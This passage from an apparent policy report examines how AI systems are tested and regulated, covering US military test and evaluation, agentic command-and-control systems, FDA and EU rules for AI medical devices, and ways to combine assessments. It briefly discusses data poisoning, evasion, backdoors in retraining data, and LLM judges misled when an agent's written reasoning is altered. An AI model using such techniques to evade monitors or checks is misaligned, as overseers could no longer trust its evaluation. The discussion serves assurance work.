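The committee divided AI into three categories by how difficult it is to test. An element, such as a route planner, is one component with little direct contact with the user. An independent system combines such elements with other software and an interface. A joint cognitive system shares the task with a person, as an aircraft does with its pilot, and testers have to study the person too. A chatbot interface can lead users to expect a joint cognitive system when they have only an independent one. The sodium monitor carries this risk, because an operator who can ask its language model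 questions may assume the model understands the plant as a colleague would.

### Four frameworks and a new set of rules

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) has adapted the stages to AI in four frameworks, which it announced in May 2024. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) defines them roughly as follows:

- **Model:** measure the model and its data on the qualities that the mission requires.
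- **Systems integration:** check that the model works reliably and securely inside the larger system.
- **Human systems integration:** find out whether the system helps people understand a situation and make good decisions.
- **Operational:** run representative missions in a realistic environment against realistic adversaries.

For the uncrewed boat, testers would first measure the detector's accuracy on images. A detector that passes this test could still fail any of the later ones. Testers would then install it and check whether the boat still stops in time when the detector responds late. They would also check whether operators ashore notice a wrong label. Finally, they would send the boat on patrol while another crew tries to deceive it.

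GAO points out that frameworks and guidebooks are mostly optional, while policies require action. In 2023 the Pentagon's independent test office had published no formal department-wide guidance on AI. That changed on 9 December 2024, when the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) took effect, with procedures for operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. *DoDM 5000.100* (2024), issued the same day, sets out how to prepare the operational and live-fire material for a programme's test master plan or strategy. It applies to systems bought through both standard and non-standard routes, which matters because AI had often been bought through non-standard ones.

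According to the *DOT&E OT&E/LFT&E Instruction Overview* (2024) from DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, both manuals implement Instruction 5000.98, which overrides any conflicting rules on operational testing in an older instruction. Developmental testing has two guidebooks, one on AI-enabled systems from February 2025 and one on autonomous systems from September 2025. The second lists Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons, among the policies that govern such tests.

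In November 2025, the Secretary of Defense ordered the department to reduce test oversight and streamline test requirements so it could deliver weapons faster. The rules for testing AI have become more specific while the department has been reducing the number of people who enforce them.

### The independent test office after the cuts

Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after scandals over weapons including the M16 rifle and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. The armed services run most tests, while DOT&E sets policy, approves the operational test plans of major programmes and assesses the results. It reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress, so a programme's managers can't easily withhold a bad result.

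In May 2025 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to drop functions that the law didn't require and to cut its staff. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office had 126 authorised civilian positions, 106 of them filled, and was cut to 30. Hegseth said the office did redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons, and estimated that the changes would save $300 million a year.

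GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that staffing partly recovered, to 45 positions by January 2026. The same table lists only 89 positions before the cut, so it may leave some out. The office oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 and 173 in 2025. That is about 2.1 programmes per position before the cut, 5.8 just after it and 3.8 in January 2026. These ratios are crude because the positions include administrative staff, but the workload has clearly risen. None of the staffing categories is specific to AI, so the figures don't show how many of the remaining staff can evaluate a learned model.

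Staff told GAO that they had been given more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. They have an interest in defending their office, but some of the damage is easy to check. The office's staff lost ready access to test data for about two months during the reorganisation, when work stopped on a support contract and the contractor had been managing the data. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that, as of February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route called the middle tier of acquisition.

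The office had also removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website by 31 July 2026, according to Senator Warren's office (2026). Warren has written to Hegseth asking him to reverse the cuts, which have left the office with far fewer people to carry out a largely unchanged legal role.

### What breaks when the system is an agent

In June 2026 the department launched Agent Network, in which AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examined whether existing methods could support that promise.

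One study screened 26 public documents, mostly from the US, the UK and NATO, and extracted 240 test practices. It sorted these by eight dimensions, including performance, robustness, security, safety and teamwork with humans, and by three stages of a system's life: testing components, testing the integrated system, and monitoring it after deployment. The study also included interviews with about a dozen experts. It then examined what each practice assumes about the system under test and found eight assumptions that hold less well for AI agents.

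| What staged testing assumes | How an agent can break the assumption |
|---|---|
| One case can stand for a class of similar cases | Two troop transfers look alike, but one leaves the main force unprotected an hour before it attacks |
| Testers can specify the inputs | The agent decides which sensors and databases to consult |
| The system's connections are fixed | It gains new tools, partners or subagents after certification |
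| Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Each step affects the next, and memory carries over between runs |
| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Memory changes the agent's behaviour under the same version number |
| The goal stays fixed | The agent reorders its priorities as the situation changes |
| Tests of the parts predict the whole | Sound plans for supplies and for strikes assume different timetables |
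| A person can supervise the system | Proposals arrive faster than an officer can examine them |

Planning mainly undermines the assumptions about classes of cases and fixed goals. An agent that moves its attention from one coast to another may have understood new intelligence correctly or misunderstood the commander, and its output could be the same either way. Richard and colleagues found no established test that distinguishes the two.

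Tool use also makes test results harder to interpret, because an agent can change its own inputs when testers change the conditions. For example, an agent that tracks ships may use radar more often in fog and other sources less. If it then performs worse, testers can't easily tell whether the fog or the change in inputs was responsible.

Testers usually repeat their tests only when developers declare a new software release, so they can miss changes that occur after deployment. An agent that has kept notes through three months of watches differs somewhat from the system that passed the test, even though its version number is the same. A new officer may be unable to tell which notes are observations and which are the agent's guesses. Richard and colleagues write that in-service monitoring detects changes in data better than changes in an agent's behaviour.

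Their analysis has important limits. The researchers did not test any agents. They inferred the problems by comparing descriptions of agents with descriptions of test methods, so agents in the field might be easier or harder to test than the analysis suggests. Secret programmes may have solved some of the problems. The researchers chose interviewees through personal relationships, so the interviewees may share the researchers' views. The finding that agents weaken all eight assumptions may also partly reflect the procedure, which looked for conflicts between agents and test methods. The researchers identify human supervision as a problem but leave the methods for testing it to future work.

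### What testers can still establish

The published methods cannot support a claim as broad as "this agent is safe for command and control", but Richard and colleagues think testers could support narrower claims as the methods mature. A hypothetical civilian example is an agent that reads the sodium monitor's diagnoses, searches the maintenance records and drafts work orders.

The applicant could start by limiting the agent to one purification system, in normal operation, and to drafts that a technician must approve. Developers of self-driving cars similarly declare the roads, weather and speeds for which a car is designed. Richard and colleagues doubt that this approach carries over easily to a battlefield, which is hard to describe in advance and where an enemy is present. A purification system has fixed pipes and known temperature limits, so a civilian assessor should find the approach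 easier to apply.

The assessor would then judge every step the agent takes to reach an answer. An agent might recommend the right thermocouple after reading the wrong plant's records, and still get full marks on a test that checks only the recommendation. Reading every step is slow, and developers often use a second language model as a judge. Richard and colleagues cite research in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but none of its actions, raised the judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%. They recommend such judges for exploring results and sorting cases, but advise against relying on them for certification.

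Some limits don't depend on the agent's judgment. A separate program can check each action just before it happens and block any work order that would disconnect two temperature sensors at once. The assessor can test that program by ordinary means, whatever the agent does. It is hard, however, to turn a goal such as "keep the loop safe" into rules precise enough for a program to enforce.

Finally, the assessor can measure how much the agent's results vary when nothing has changed. Richard and colleagues cite a study which found that, for seven of ten recent designs for coordinating several agents, the reported improvement was smaller than the variation between runs. For an agent with memory, the assessor should measure this variation both with an empty memory and with one built up over weeks of use.

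### Combining simulation with field trials

The Department of Defense describes developmental testing as a continuum from the contractor's own checks into operations, using live, virtual and constructive systems. In a live test, real people use real equipment. In a virtual test, real people use simulated equipment, like reactor operators in a training simulator. In a constructive test, the people are simulated too, so a computer can run thousands of cases overnight. The National Academies committee also recommends digital twins (detailed computer models of a particular system) and tests that connect real hardware to a simulation.

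Cheap simulated runs are useful as evidence only if someone checks them against the real system. One way is to repeat a random sample of the simulated scenarios in the field and correct for the difference:

field failure rate ≈ simulated rate in all runs + (field rate − simulated rate) in the repeated runs

In an invented example, the uncrewed boat fails to stop for a vessel in 6% of 10,000 simulated approaches. The assessor repeats 100 of these approaches at sea. The boat failed in four of the 100 in simulation, and at sea it fails in the same four and five others. The corrected estimate is 6% + (9% − 4%) = 11%, which is higher than the 9% measured at sea because the 100 approaches happened to be slightly easier than average.

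The standard error, a measure of how far chance could shift the result, is about 2.2 percentage points for the corrected estimate and 2.9 for the sea trials alone. Adding the simulator therefore makes 100 sea trials about as precise as 170 without it. The precision improves only because the simulator and the boat failed in the same scenarios. If the simulator's four failures had all been in scenarios where the real boat succeeded, the standard error would be about 3.6 points, and the assessor would do better to ignore the simulator.

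For the sodium monitor, the assessor could compare a simulator with METL in this way, and later METL with a power plant. The correction covers only faults that someone can safely reproduce on the real system. For a frozen pipe or a badly clogged trap, the assessor may have only simulation results, which the report should identify separately.

### Lessons for a civilian assessor

In its 2025 report, GAO found that the Pentagon's test policies for the two purchasing routes that account for most spending mostly did not require programmes to involve testers early, test repeatedly or get regular feedback from users. Major programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver their first capability. GAO made 13 recommendations, and the Pentagon fully agreed with seven.

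For the pump monitor, an assessor who arrives before training can ask the developers to set aside all the data from one pump, which takes little effort then but may be impossible after training. However, early involvement can compromise independence, since people who helped design a system may be reluctant to fail it. The assessor can reduce this risk by advising on what evidence the review will need, leaving design choices to the applicant, and having different people run the final tests.

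DOT&E was independent by law, but the Secretary could still remove most of its staff, and it lost ready access to test data when work on one support contract stopped. To be independent in practice, a civilian assessor needs its own copy of the test data, a budget that the applicant can't cut, and staff who understand the technology. Publishing the results also helps, because others can then notice if the reports stop.

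**Retest after changes.** The National Academies committee agreed with DOT&E that the military should operationally test every substantive update to a mission- or safety-critical AI system before using it. The test can be short, perhaps on a digital twin, and its length should depend on how much has changed. But a short test can easily miss a moderate loss of performance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the success rate from 85% to 80%, at the usual 5% significance level, an assessor needs about

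n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.85 × 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.20) / 0.05² ≈ 900

independent runs of each version. Giving both versions the same scenarios can reduce this a lot. If the new version fails in 6% of scenarios where the old one succeeded, and succeeds in 1% where the old one failed, about 220 scenarios are enough. An agent whose results vary from run to run will disagree with itself more often, so the saving will be smaller.

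An agent can also change without an update. Richard and colleagues suggest giving test results an expiry condition and making someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty. For the maintenance agent, the approval might lapse after six months, or sooner if the agent gains access to a new database. The plant would name the manager who must then stop using the agent.

### Where military practice transfers poorly

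The army can fire at its own vehicle to see what breaks, but civilian assessors will not wreck a pump in an operating reactor or let a diagnostic system miss a patient's cancer to see how the staff respond. They therefore have to rely more on simulators, old records and running the AI in parallel with existing methods before anyone acts on its answers.

The decision that follows testing also differs between military and plant use. Troops learn about a weapon's limitations from operational tests, and a commander may sensibly accept a known weakness if the alternative is to fight without the weapon. A plant without the sodium monitor can usually keep inspecting its cold trap by hand, so urgency is a much weaker reason to accept a system that missed its threshold, particularly when the people at risk live nearby and had no part in the decision.

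Military testers also work for the system's buyer, which can make access to data a condition of the contract. A civilian regulator usually deals with a plant owner, who may have bought the AI years earlier under a contract that gives no such access.

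## AI medical devices under United States and European Union rules

Medical regulators can keep an AI device off the market until its maker supplies the required evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has three main routes to market. Under 510(k), a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. De Novo covers new types of device with low or moderate risk. Premarket approval, the strictest route, requires the company to show with its own evidence that the device is reasonably safe and effective.

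The FDA cleared nearly all AI devices in US clinical practice through its 510(k) pathway, which doesn't require prospective tests on people, according to *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). Claire, a scanner for breast cancer surgery, went through premarket approval, the FDA's strictest pathway, so more evidence about it is public than for most AI devices.

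### A scanner for breast surgery

In a lumpectomy, a surgeon removes a breast tumour but keeps the breast. Pathologists later examine the edges, or margins, of the removed tissue. Cancer at a margin (a "positive" margin) suggests some remains in the patient, who often needs a second operation. Claire scans the tissue with near-infrared light during the first operation, and a neural network marks suspicious areas. The surgeon then decides whether to remove another thin layer, called a shave. Claire is approved for detection alongside other methods, but not for diagnosis.

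The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2026) describes the evidence behind the approval on 3 March 2026. Perimeter Medical Imaging AI trained the network on tissue from 180 people and tested it in a randomised trial at 11 US sites. The company updated the network halfway through the trial, without using the trial's results, and then froze it. Only patients from the second half were included in the effectiveness analysis, which kept the test data separate from development.

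Of the 206 patients in the device group, 35 still had a positive margin after the surgeon had finished the usual procedure, and 28 still had one after the surgeon used Claire. The improvement was seven patients, or 3.4% of the group (95% confidence interval 1.4% to 6.9%). The company had to show a figure above 1%.

That was a low bar. An extra shave can remove missed cancer by luck, and the test counted only patients who improved. With Claire's help, surgeons judged 121 of 1,330 margins suspicious, or about 9%. Of the 35 patients, 24 had exactly one positive margin. If surgeons had picked 9% of the margins at random, they would have cleared about

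24 × 0.09 ≈ 2 patients

which is 1% of the group. Seven is clearly better than two, so Claire probably does help surgeons choose where to cut. But a device could have come close to the 1% goal just by prompting surgeons to remove more tissue.

The summary also gives accuracy figures for individual margins. The rows below use slightly different sets of margins, so small differences between rows mean little.

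| Who or what decides | Diseased margins detected | Healthy margins correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon with the usual methods | 48.7% | 72.1% |
| Surgeon with the usual methods, then Claire | 61.5% | 65.8% |
| Network alone, lower threshold | 88% | 25% |
| Network alone, higher threshold | 45% | 70% |

Reporting only the network's 88% would have greatly overstated the benefit. Of the 65 diseased margins that remained after the usual procedure, the network alone flagged 55 at the lower threshold, but surgeons using the Claire device identified only 16. They had good reason to doubt the flags, because the network also marked 915 of 1,265 healthy margins. Even so, about a third of the patients had at least one unnecessary shave because of the device. The FDA found no effect on complications or on patients' satisfaction.

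The data don't fully support some of the agency's conclusions. It counts 19 patients as having benefited, including two in whom the surgeon detected cancer with Claire but didn't remove it. It also reports no clinically meaningful difference between age groups, although surgeons identified 3 of 21 diseased margins in women aged 51 to 64 and 11 of 34 in women aged 65 or over. These samples are too small to establish a difference or rule one out.

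In the trial's device group, 9.2% of patients had a second lumpectomy, but the summary doesn't give the same figure for the control group. Without it, a reader can't tell whether Claire reduced repeat surgery, which is one of the main reasons to use it.

### What the security evidence covers

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has covered new applications since March 2023. It applies to "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The applicant must submit a plan to address vulnerabilities that emerge after sale, follow processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and supply a software bill of materials.

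Claire's summary covers cybersecurity in one row of a table. The row lists access controls, anonymised exports, malware protection, activity logs and a penetration test by an outside company, with the result "Passed". It doesn't identify the testers, describe any weaknesses they found or explain what counted as a pass.

The network's own row in the same table covers accuracy. Neither row mentions an attempt to fool the network, poison its training data or copy it. Outsiders therefore have no evidence of a model-vulnerability assessment, though the company may have done one. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* warns that public summaries leave out most of the information an application may contain.

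How much this matters depends on who could reach the device. An outsider can't easily put a deceptive object in front of a scanner in an operating theatre. An intruder on the hospital network might be able to alter a scan before the neural network receives it, but ordinary security controls can reduce that risk. Poisoned training data is probably the greater concern, because Perimeter plans to retrain the neural network.

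The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) sets five objectives that apply to devices with AI: authenticity (including integrity), authorisation, availability, confidentiality, and secure and timely updates. A device can have good conventional security and still contain a model that is easily made to give wrong results. For example, altering a stored scan violates integrity, but an unaltered scan of unusual tissue could also cause an error without violating any of the five objectives.

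The guidance treats managing security risk and managing safety risk as separate processes because the possible harms and the factors that determine them differ. It gives the example of a thermometer, which needs few protections on its own but many more if it is part of a safety-critical control loop. The two processes must still be linked so that a control for one risk doesn't create another. For instance, a login screen that locks after three wrong passwords could keep out an intruder but also delay a surgeon. The reasoning is similar to that of the Sandia method, in which separate specialists have to see each other's results.

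### Which US documents are in force

| Document | Status | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Section 524B | In effect since 29 March 2023 | Binding law |
| Guidance on device cybersecurity | Final; current version issued 3 February 2026 | Recommendations |
| Guidance on pre-agreed plans for changes to AI | Final, August 2025 | Recommendations |
| Guidance on AI-enabled devices in general | Draft, January 2025 | None; marked "Not for Implementation" |

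The FDA's February 2026 cybersecurity guidance replaced a version from June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026), the FDA classed the revision as minor and made it mainly to match its new quality management regulation. An applicant can depart from the guidance but must still comply with section 524B.

The FDA's general guidance on AI, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, covers devices from design to monitoring after sale. It also discusses threats to the model, including data poisoning and evasion. The agency's most direct advice on such attacks seems to be in the document with the least authority, since Chen (2026), in *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance*, still described it as a draft in May 2026. The FDA's agenda lists the final version among its lower priorities.

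### Changing the model after approval

A company normally needs new permission from the FDA to make a significant change to a device. A predetermined change control plan lets the company agree on some changes with the FDA in advance. The plan describes what the company may alter, how it will test the result and what counts as a pass. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the company can make those changes without a new application. The FDA's final guidance on such plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) reports that the guidance also covers labelling and explains when a change still requires an application.

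Claire's plan allows Perimeter to retrain the network on new clinical data and move to a more efficient design. The new network must be "non-inferior" to the authorised version, meaning no worse by more than a set margin, in sensitivity, specificity and area under the ROC curve. The comparison uses part of a test set that the company keeps locked away. Comparing each update with the authorised version, instead of the previous update, prevents a series of small losses from adding up.

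The summary doesn't give the margin, and a small test set can't support a strict one. Suppose the set contains 120 diseased margins, the number in the trial's analysis of the network alone, and the old and new networks disagree on 10% of them. The standard error of the difference in sensitivity is about

√(0.10 / 120) ≈ 2.9 percentage points

Even if both networks detected the same number of diseased margins, the 95% confidence interval would include a loss of 5.7 points for the new one, so the company couldn't show that the loss was less than five points. Reusing the same locked cases for many updates would weaken the evidence further, because the developers would gradually learn which designs do well on them.

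These tests also wouldn't reveal a backdoor in the new training data, and the summary lists no security test for AI updates. Perimeter may check its data in other ways, but an assessor would want the plan to specify who can alter the new records and how the company would detect any changes.

Most AI devices still have no change plan. The consultancy Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) counts 86 AI devices the FDA authorised between April and June 2026, and the records for 12 of them mention a change plan. One device with an authorised plan is ArteraAI Breast, which analyses pathology images to estimate a breast cancer patient's prognosis (FDA, 2026).

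The FDA can also ask for monitoring after sale. For Allix5, which estimates a patient's risk, the agency lists a monitoring plan among the measures against inaccurate results. Monitoring could detect a gradual loss of accuracy in hospitals, which a locked test set can't.

### The European route

In the European Union, manufacturers normally need a certificate from a notified body for all but the lowest-risk medical devices. A notified body is an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to check devices, and no central agency approves most devices. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, so the two are not completely independent of each other.

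The notified body assesses the device under the Medical Device Regulation or, for laboratory tests, a parallel regulation. The AI Act adds requirements if the AI is the device or a safety component of it, and the device needs a notified body's assessment. According to COMPAMED's *AI Medical Devices*, the device regulations require clinical evidence, while the AI Act sets requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity but doesn't mention clinical evaluation.

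Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to reach appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain them throughout its life. Robustness here means coping with errors and faults. Cybersecurity includes, where appropriate, measures against data poisoning, poisoned pre-trained components, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. If Perimeter applied in Europe under these rules, its notified body would therefore have to consider attacks on the network, which the US summary doesn't mention.

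Article 15 doesn't define an "appropriate" level or set a pass mark. Perimeter could reasonably argue that it needs few measures against deceptive inputs in an operating theatre. The notified body would have to judge that argument, and two bodies might disagree.

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, the AI requirements for medical devices "shall be part of" the existing device assessment rather than a separate review. One notified body therefore has to examine performance, attacks on the model and conventional cybersecurity together. At least as written, the EU process is closer to Sandia's combined assessment than the US process is.

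### When Article 15 will apply

The AI Act's requirements for AI in medical devices were due to apply from 2 August 2027. The amending regulation, adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed them by a year because standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amending regulation takes effect |
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for European Commission guidelines on combining the AI Act with product rules |
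| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which overlapping duties it will limit |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for notified bodies that already assess devices to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 15 begins to apply to AI in medical devices |

The date for high-risk uses listed in a different part of the act is 2 December 2027. A medical device that also falls into one of those categories follows the device procedure.

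A device already on the EU market before the rules apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. If Perimeter sold its first Claire in Europe in July 2028, it could keep selling the same model without meeting Article 15, whereas if it waited until September it would have to comply from the start. The exemption could encourage manufacturers to keep an old network in service instead of retraining it, though it is unclear whether routine retraining would count as a significant change.

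The act also has a rough equivalent of the American change plans. For systems that continue to learn after sale, changes that the manufacturer specified and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

The Commission can still limit how Article 15 applies to medical devices where device law already gives equal or better protection, provided that overall protection doesn't fall. The amendment also treats products that meet the Cyber Resilience Act as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, but this doesn't apply to medical devices because that act doesn't cover them.

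The amendment moved machinery to a section of the AI Act's annex where most of the act does not apply directly. It left medical devices where they were, but the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would revise both the device regulations and that annex. If legislators moved devices to the same section, protection against attacks on models would depend on what they added to device law.

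### The missing standards

A manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has formally recognised, can presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirement. Most of the standards for the AI Act are unfinished. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards portal, shows that the standard for quality management systems had been published by July 2026, while those for risk management, data quality, cybersecurity and computer vision accuracy were still in development.

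The draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, covers the attacks listed in Article 15. According to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, it gives objective criteria for judging whether a countermeasure is adequate, which would help notified bodies decide consistently. The draft entered public enquiry in May 2026 and isn't yet harmonised (iTeh Standards, *prEN 18282*, 2026).

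In October 2025, the European standards organisations decided to save time by skipping the final vote on some AI standards if the enquiry goes well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments from the enquiry would then wait for the next version. A first edition could therefore be published with faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

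Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity together, but the European Commission requested separate specifications for each, according to its *General FAQ*. A notified body could assign each standard to a different specialist, but someone would still have to check, for example, whether a defence against evasion makes the device miss more tumours.

### What happens after approval

Few studies have measured whether AI devices help patients. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) examined devices that the FDA had cleared, 78% of them for radiology. Only three, about 0.2%, had been tested on patient outcomes. The others may still be accurate and useful, but accuracy alone doesn't establish a benefit to patients. Even Claire's trial measured margins rather than cancer recurrence.

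*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a cohort study, found that few AI devices had been formally withdrawn. Missing information on clinical performance was one of the factors most strongly associated with a higher risk of recall. The study can't show that better trials would have prevented the recalls, because companies that run good trials may also write better software. The FDA's summaries also omit so much that some devices with missing information may have been tested without the results being published.

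These findings support stricter performance reviews but provide little evidence about security. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps* sorts the causes of recalls into diagnostic or measurement errors, loss or delay of function, physical hazards, biochemical hazards and changes after sale. It has no category for security, so a recall after an intrusion would probably appear as a diagnostic error or a loss of function. The studies also do not compare devices whose performance and security were reviewed separately with devices that had a joint review, so it is still unknown whether a joint review prevents more failures.

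The consultancy Rubrum Advising petitioned the FDA to exempt four types of radiology device from 510(k) review before sale. The agency rejected the arguments in April 2026, as AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports, because a company with one clearance isn't necessarily proficient in the processes it would need for future devices. In 2025, the FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices through 510(k), or about one every working day.

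## Combining the three assessments into one decision

A regulator has to approve a system, refuse it, or approve it with conditions. The three assessments alone don't determine this decision because they produce different kinds of results: a miss rate, a list of successful attacks, and a list of weaknesses in files and networks. The cases so far provide few examples of combining these results.

| Case | Assessor | Access | Assessments | How the results came together | Real decision |
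|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium monitor (mock review) | Sandia, with the NRC as regulator | A mock application, plus requests for more information | Headings for all three, but no published attacks | Five headings, with no published verdict | No |
| Pump monitor | The NRC staff who built it | Everything except plant data | Performance | Nothing to combine | No |
| Uncrewed boat | Researchers at the university that operates it | The model, its training data and the boat | Model vulnerability, with some cybersecurity checks | A list of weaknesses and fixes | No |
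| Weld inspection (British sandbox) | Regulators and companies together | Parts of a mock case | Performance, on paper | A partial safety case | No |
| US weapons | The armed services, with an independent test office for major programmes | The complete system | Performance and cybersecurity; in 2023, attacks on models had no settled place | Reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress | Yes |
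| Claire breast scanner | The FDA, using the company's evidence | Trial results and documents | Performance and a penetration test; the public summary mentions no attack on the model | One judgement that the device is reasonably safe and effective | Yes, approval in March 2026 |

Both cases that led to real decisions are missing an assessment of attacks on the model. A team did attack the model on the boat, but no regulator was waiting for the result. Secrecy may explain part of this, since companies and armed forces don't publish everything they test. But none of these cases shows all three assessments contributing to one real approval, so the evidence on how to combine them comes from proposals, small trials and arithmetic.

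### Why three passes don't make one

Separate safety and cybersecurity reviews can both miss the same weakness. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by staff at the Pentagon's AI office, gives the example of a robot. Penetration testers look for familiar software flaws, and a safety board confirms that the mechanical parts are reliable. Neither checks whether a deceptive pattern in front of the camera could make the robot move dangerously, so the robot passes both reviews. The reviewers also use different terms, with safety engineers talking about hazards and mishaps and cyber specialists about threats and exploits.

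Averaging the three scores can hide a serious weakness in one of them. Suppose an assessor gives a sodium monitor 9 out of 10 for performance and 8 for resistance to attacks on the model, but only 2 for cybersecurity, because anyone with a plant account can edit the alarm threshold. The average is 6.3, so the monitor would pass if the pass mark were 6, even though an intruder could defeat it through that one weakness.

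The method for combining results should keep that file visible no matter how well the monitor does elsewhere, and it should lead two competent assessors to roughly the same answer.

### Mapping findings to concerns

Sandia's risk tables would list the editable threshold next to a missed clog in the cold trap, which the stakeholder rated high. Nobody adds the results into a total, so good results elsewhere can't cancel out that high rating.

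The weakness can still be overlooked if the stakeholder underrates the concern or never thinks of it. Smith's templates record the stakeholder's and specialists' ratings separately, with no rule for resolving differences. If the specialists rate a weakness high and the stakeholder rates its consequence low, one team might treat it as urgent and another might postpone it. Sandia has published no test of whether two teams would agree.

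### Maturity levels, and an early test of them

The Trust Calibration Maturity Model from the mock review keeps its five scores separate, so a low security score stays visible. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) derives one overall rating.

Their assessor interviews everyone from managers to users, collects data, code and documents, and grades each topic as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading. Each topic gets one grade for the process the team followed and another for the outcome. The lowest grade then determines the rating:

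1. The assessor lacked the access needed to grade something.
2. At least one grade is "lagging".
3. The lowest grade is "basic".
4. Every grade is "intermediate" or better.

If the assessor grades protection of the threshold file as lagging, the monitor gets an overall 2, however accurate it is. A separate rating for lack of access is clearer than the single "high risk" rating in Sandia's performance rubric.

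The rule has two flaws, however. First, Kim and colleagues weight all topics equally, so undocumented decisions lower the rating to 2, just as having no way to switch off a harmful model does. A regulator who sees only the 2 can't tell which problem caused it. Second, a 1 overrides a 2. If the applicant withholds one file and the assessor finds a dangerous fault elsewhere, the overall rating is "inadequate access", which sounds like an administrative problem. The report also rates each stage of the system's life, but the same flaws can affect a stage's rating. An assessor should therefore list every low grade next to the overall rating.

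Kim and colleagues tried the framework on two systems. One tagged business documents at a large company, which had already withdrawn it. The other was meant to help a public agency allocate housing assistance and was still in testing. The researchers interviewed four people about the first and seven about the second.

The interviews did uncover real problems. Managers had pushed for the tagging tool because they wanted to show that the business was doing something with AI, and the developers hadn't properly consulted the tool's users. One interviewee described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". In the housing project, a user wanted to know how the model affected people but had no way to find out. Staff had left both projects and taken knowledge with them, which is another reason for an assessor to start early.

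The pilots are a weak test of the ratings, though. The researchers collected no data, performance results or documentation, so they tried only the process half of the framework. They also graded the tagging tool with a scheme they had designed using interviews about that same tool. Neither system had a safety function, and no second assessor graded either of them.

Kim and colleagues also interviewed six experts after a ten-minute presentation of the framework. Two didn't expect many errors. Three thought that assessors' skills and judgements might differ, and one of them warned that the resulting errors could be "quite severe" for a risky system. Another expert couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with volunteering for such a review. That matters less in regulated uses, because the applicant can't choose whether to be reviewed.

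### A safety case

A safety case is a structured argument like the ones in the British sandbox. Kapusta and colleagues want one argument to cover performance, safety, security and legal duties. For the sodium monitor, the main claim might be that the plant can rely on it without exceeding an agreed accident rate. It would depend on four others:

- The monitor detects enough faults.
- Nobody can make it miss them through its inputs or calibration data.
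- The plant runs the program and settings that the assessor tested.
- Staff will notice if any of this stops being true.

Because the threshold can be edited, the third claim fails, and so does the main claim, which depends on it. The first claim is also weaker, because the measured miss rate applies only to the threshold used in the test. Of the four methods, a safety case is the best at exposing this kind of dependence, but only if someone writes down the third claim. The applicant, who writes the argument, may not think of that claim or may prefer to leave it out, so the most useful thing an assessor can do is often to look for missing claims.

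A long argument can also look stronger than it is. If it depends on ten independent claims and the assessor is 95% sure of each, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

Two assessors could easily disagree about whether the evidence for a claim is good enough, because Kapusta and colleagues leave the criteria to the system's developers and don't say which test methods to use. They report no trial of the framework and say that programmes would need more detail to apply it.

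### Executable rules

The fourth approach encodes the judgement in a program. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026), an assessor inspects evidence such as configuration files and scan reports, then scores each security control from 0 to 3. For example, when scoring limits on how often users can query a model, 0 means no limit, 1 means a fixed limit, 2 means a separate limit for each customer, and 3 means a limit that adapts to what users do.

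The program then works out how well the controls block each attack technique in ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Some controls are mandatory, while others can substitute for each other:

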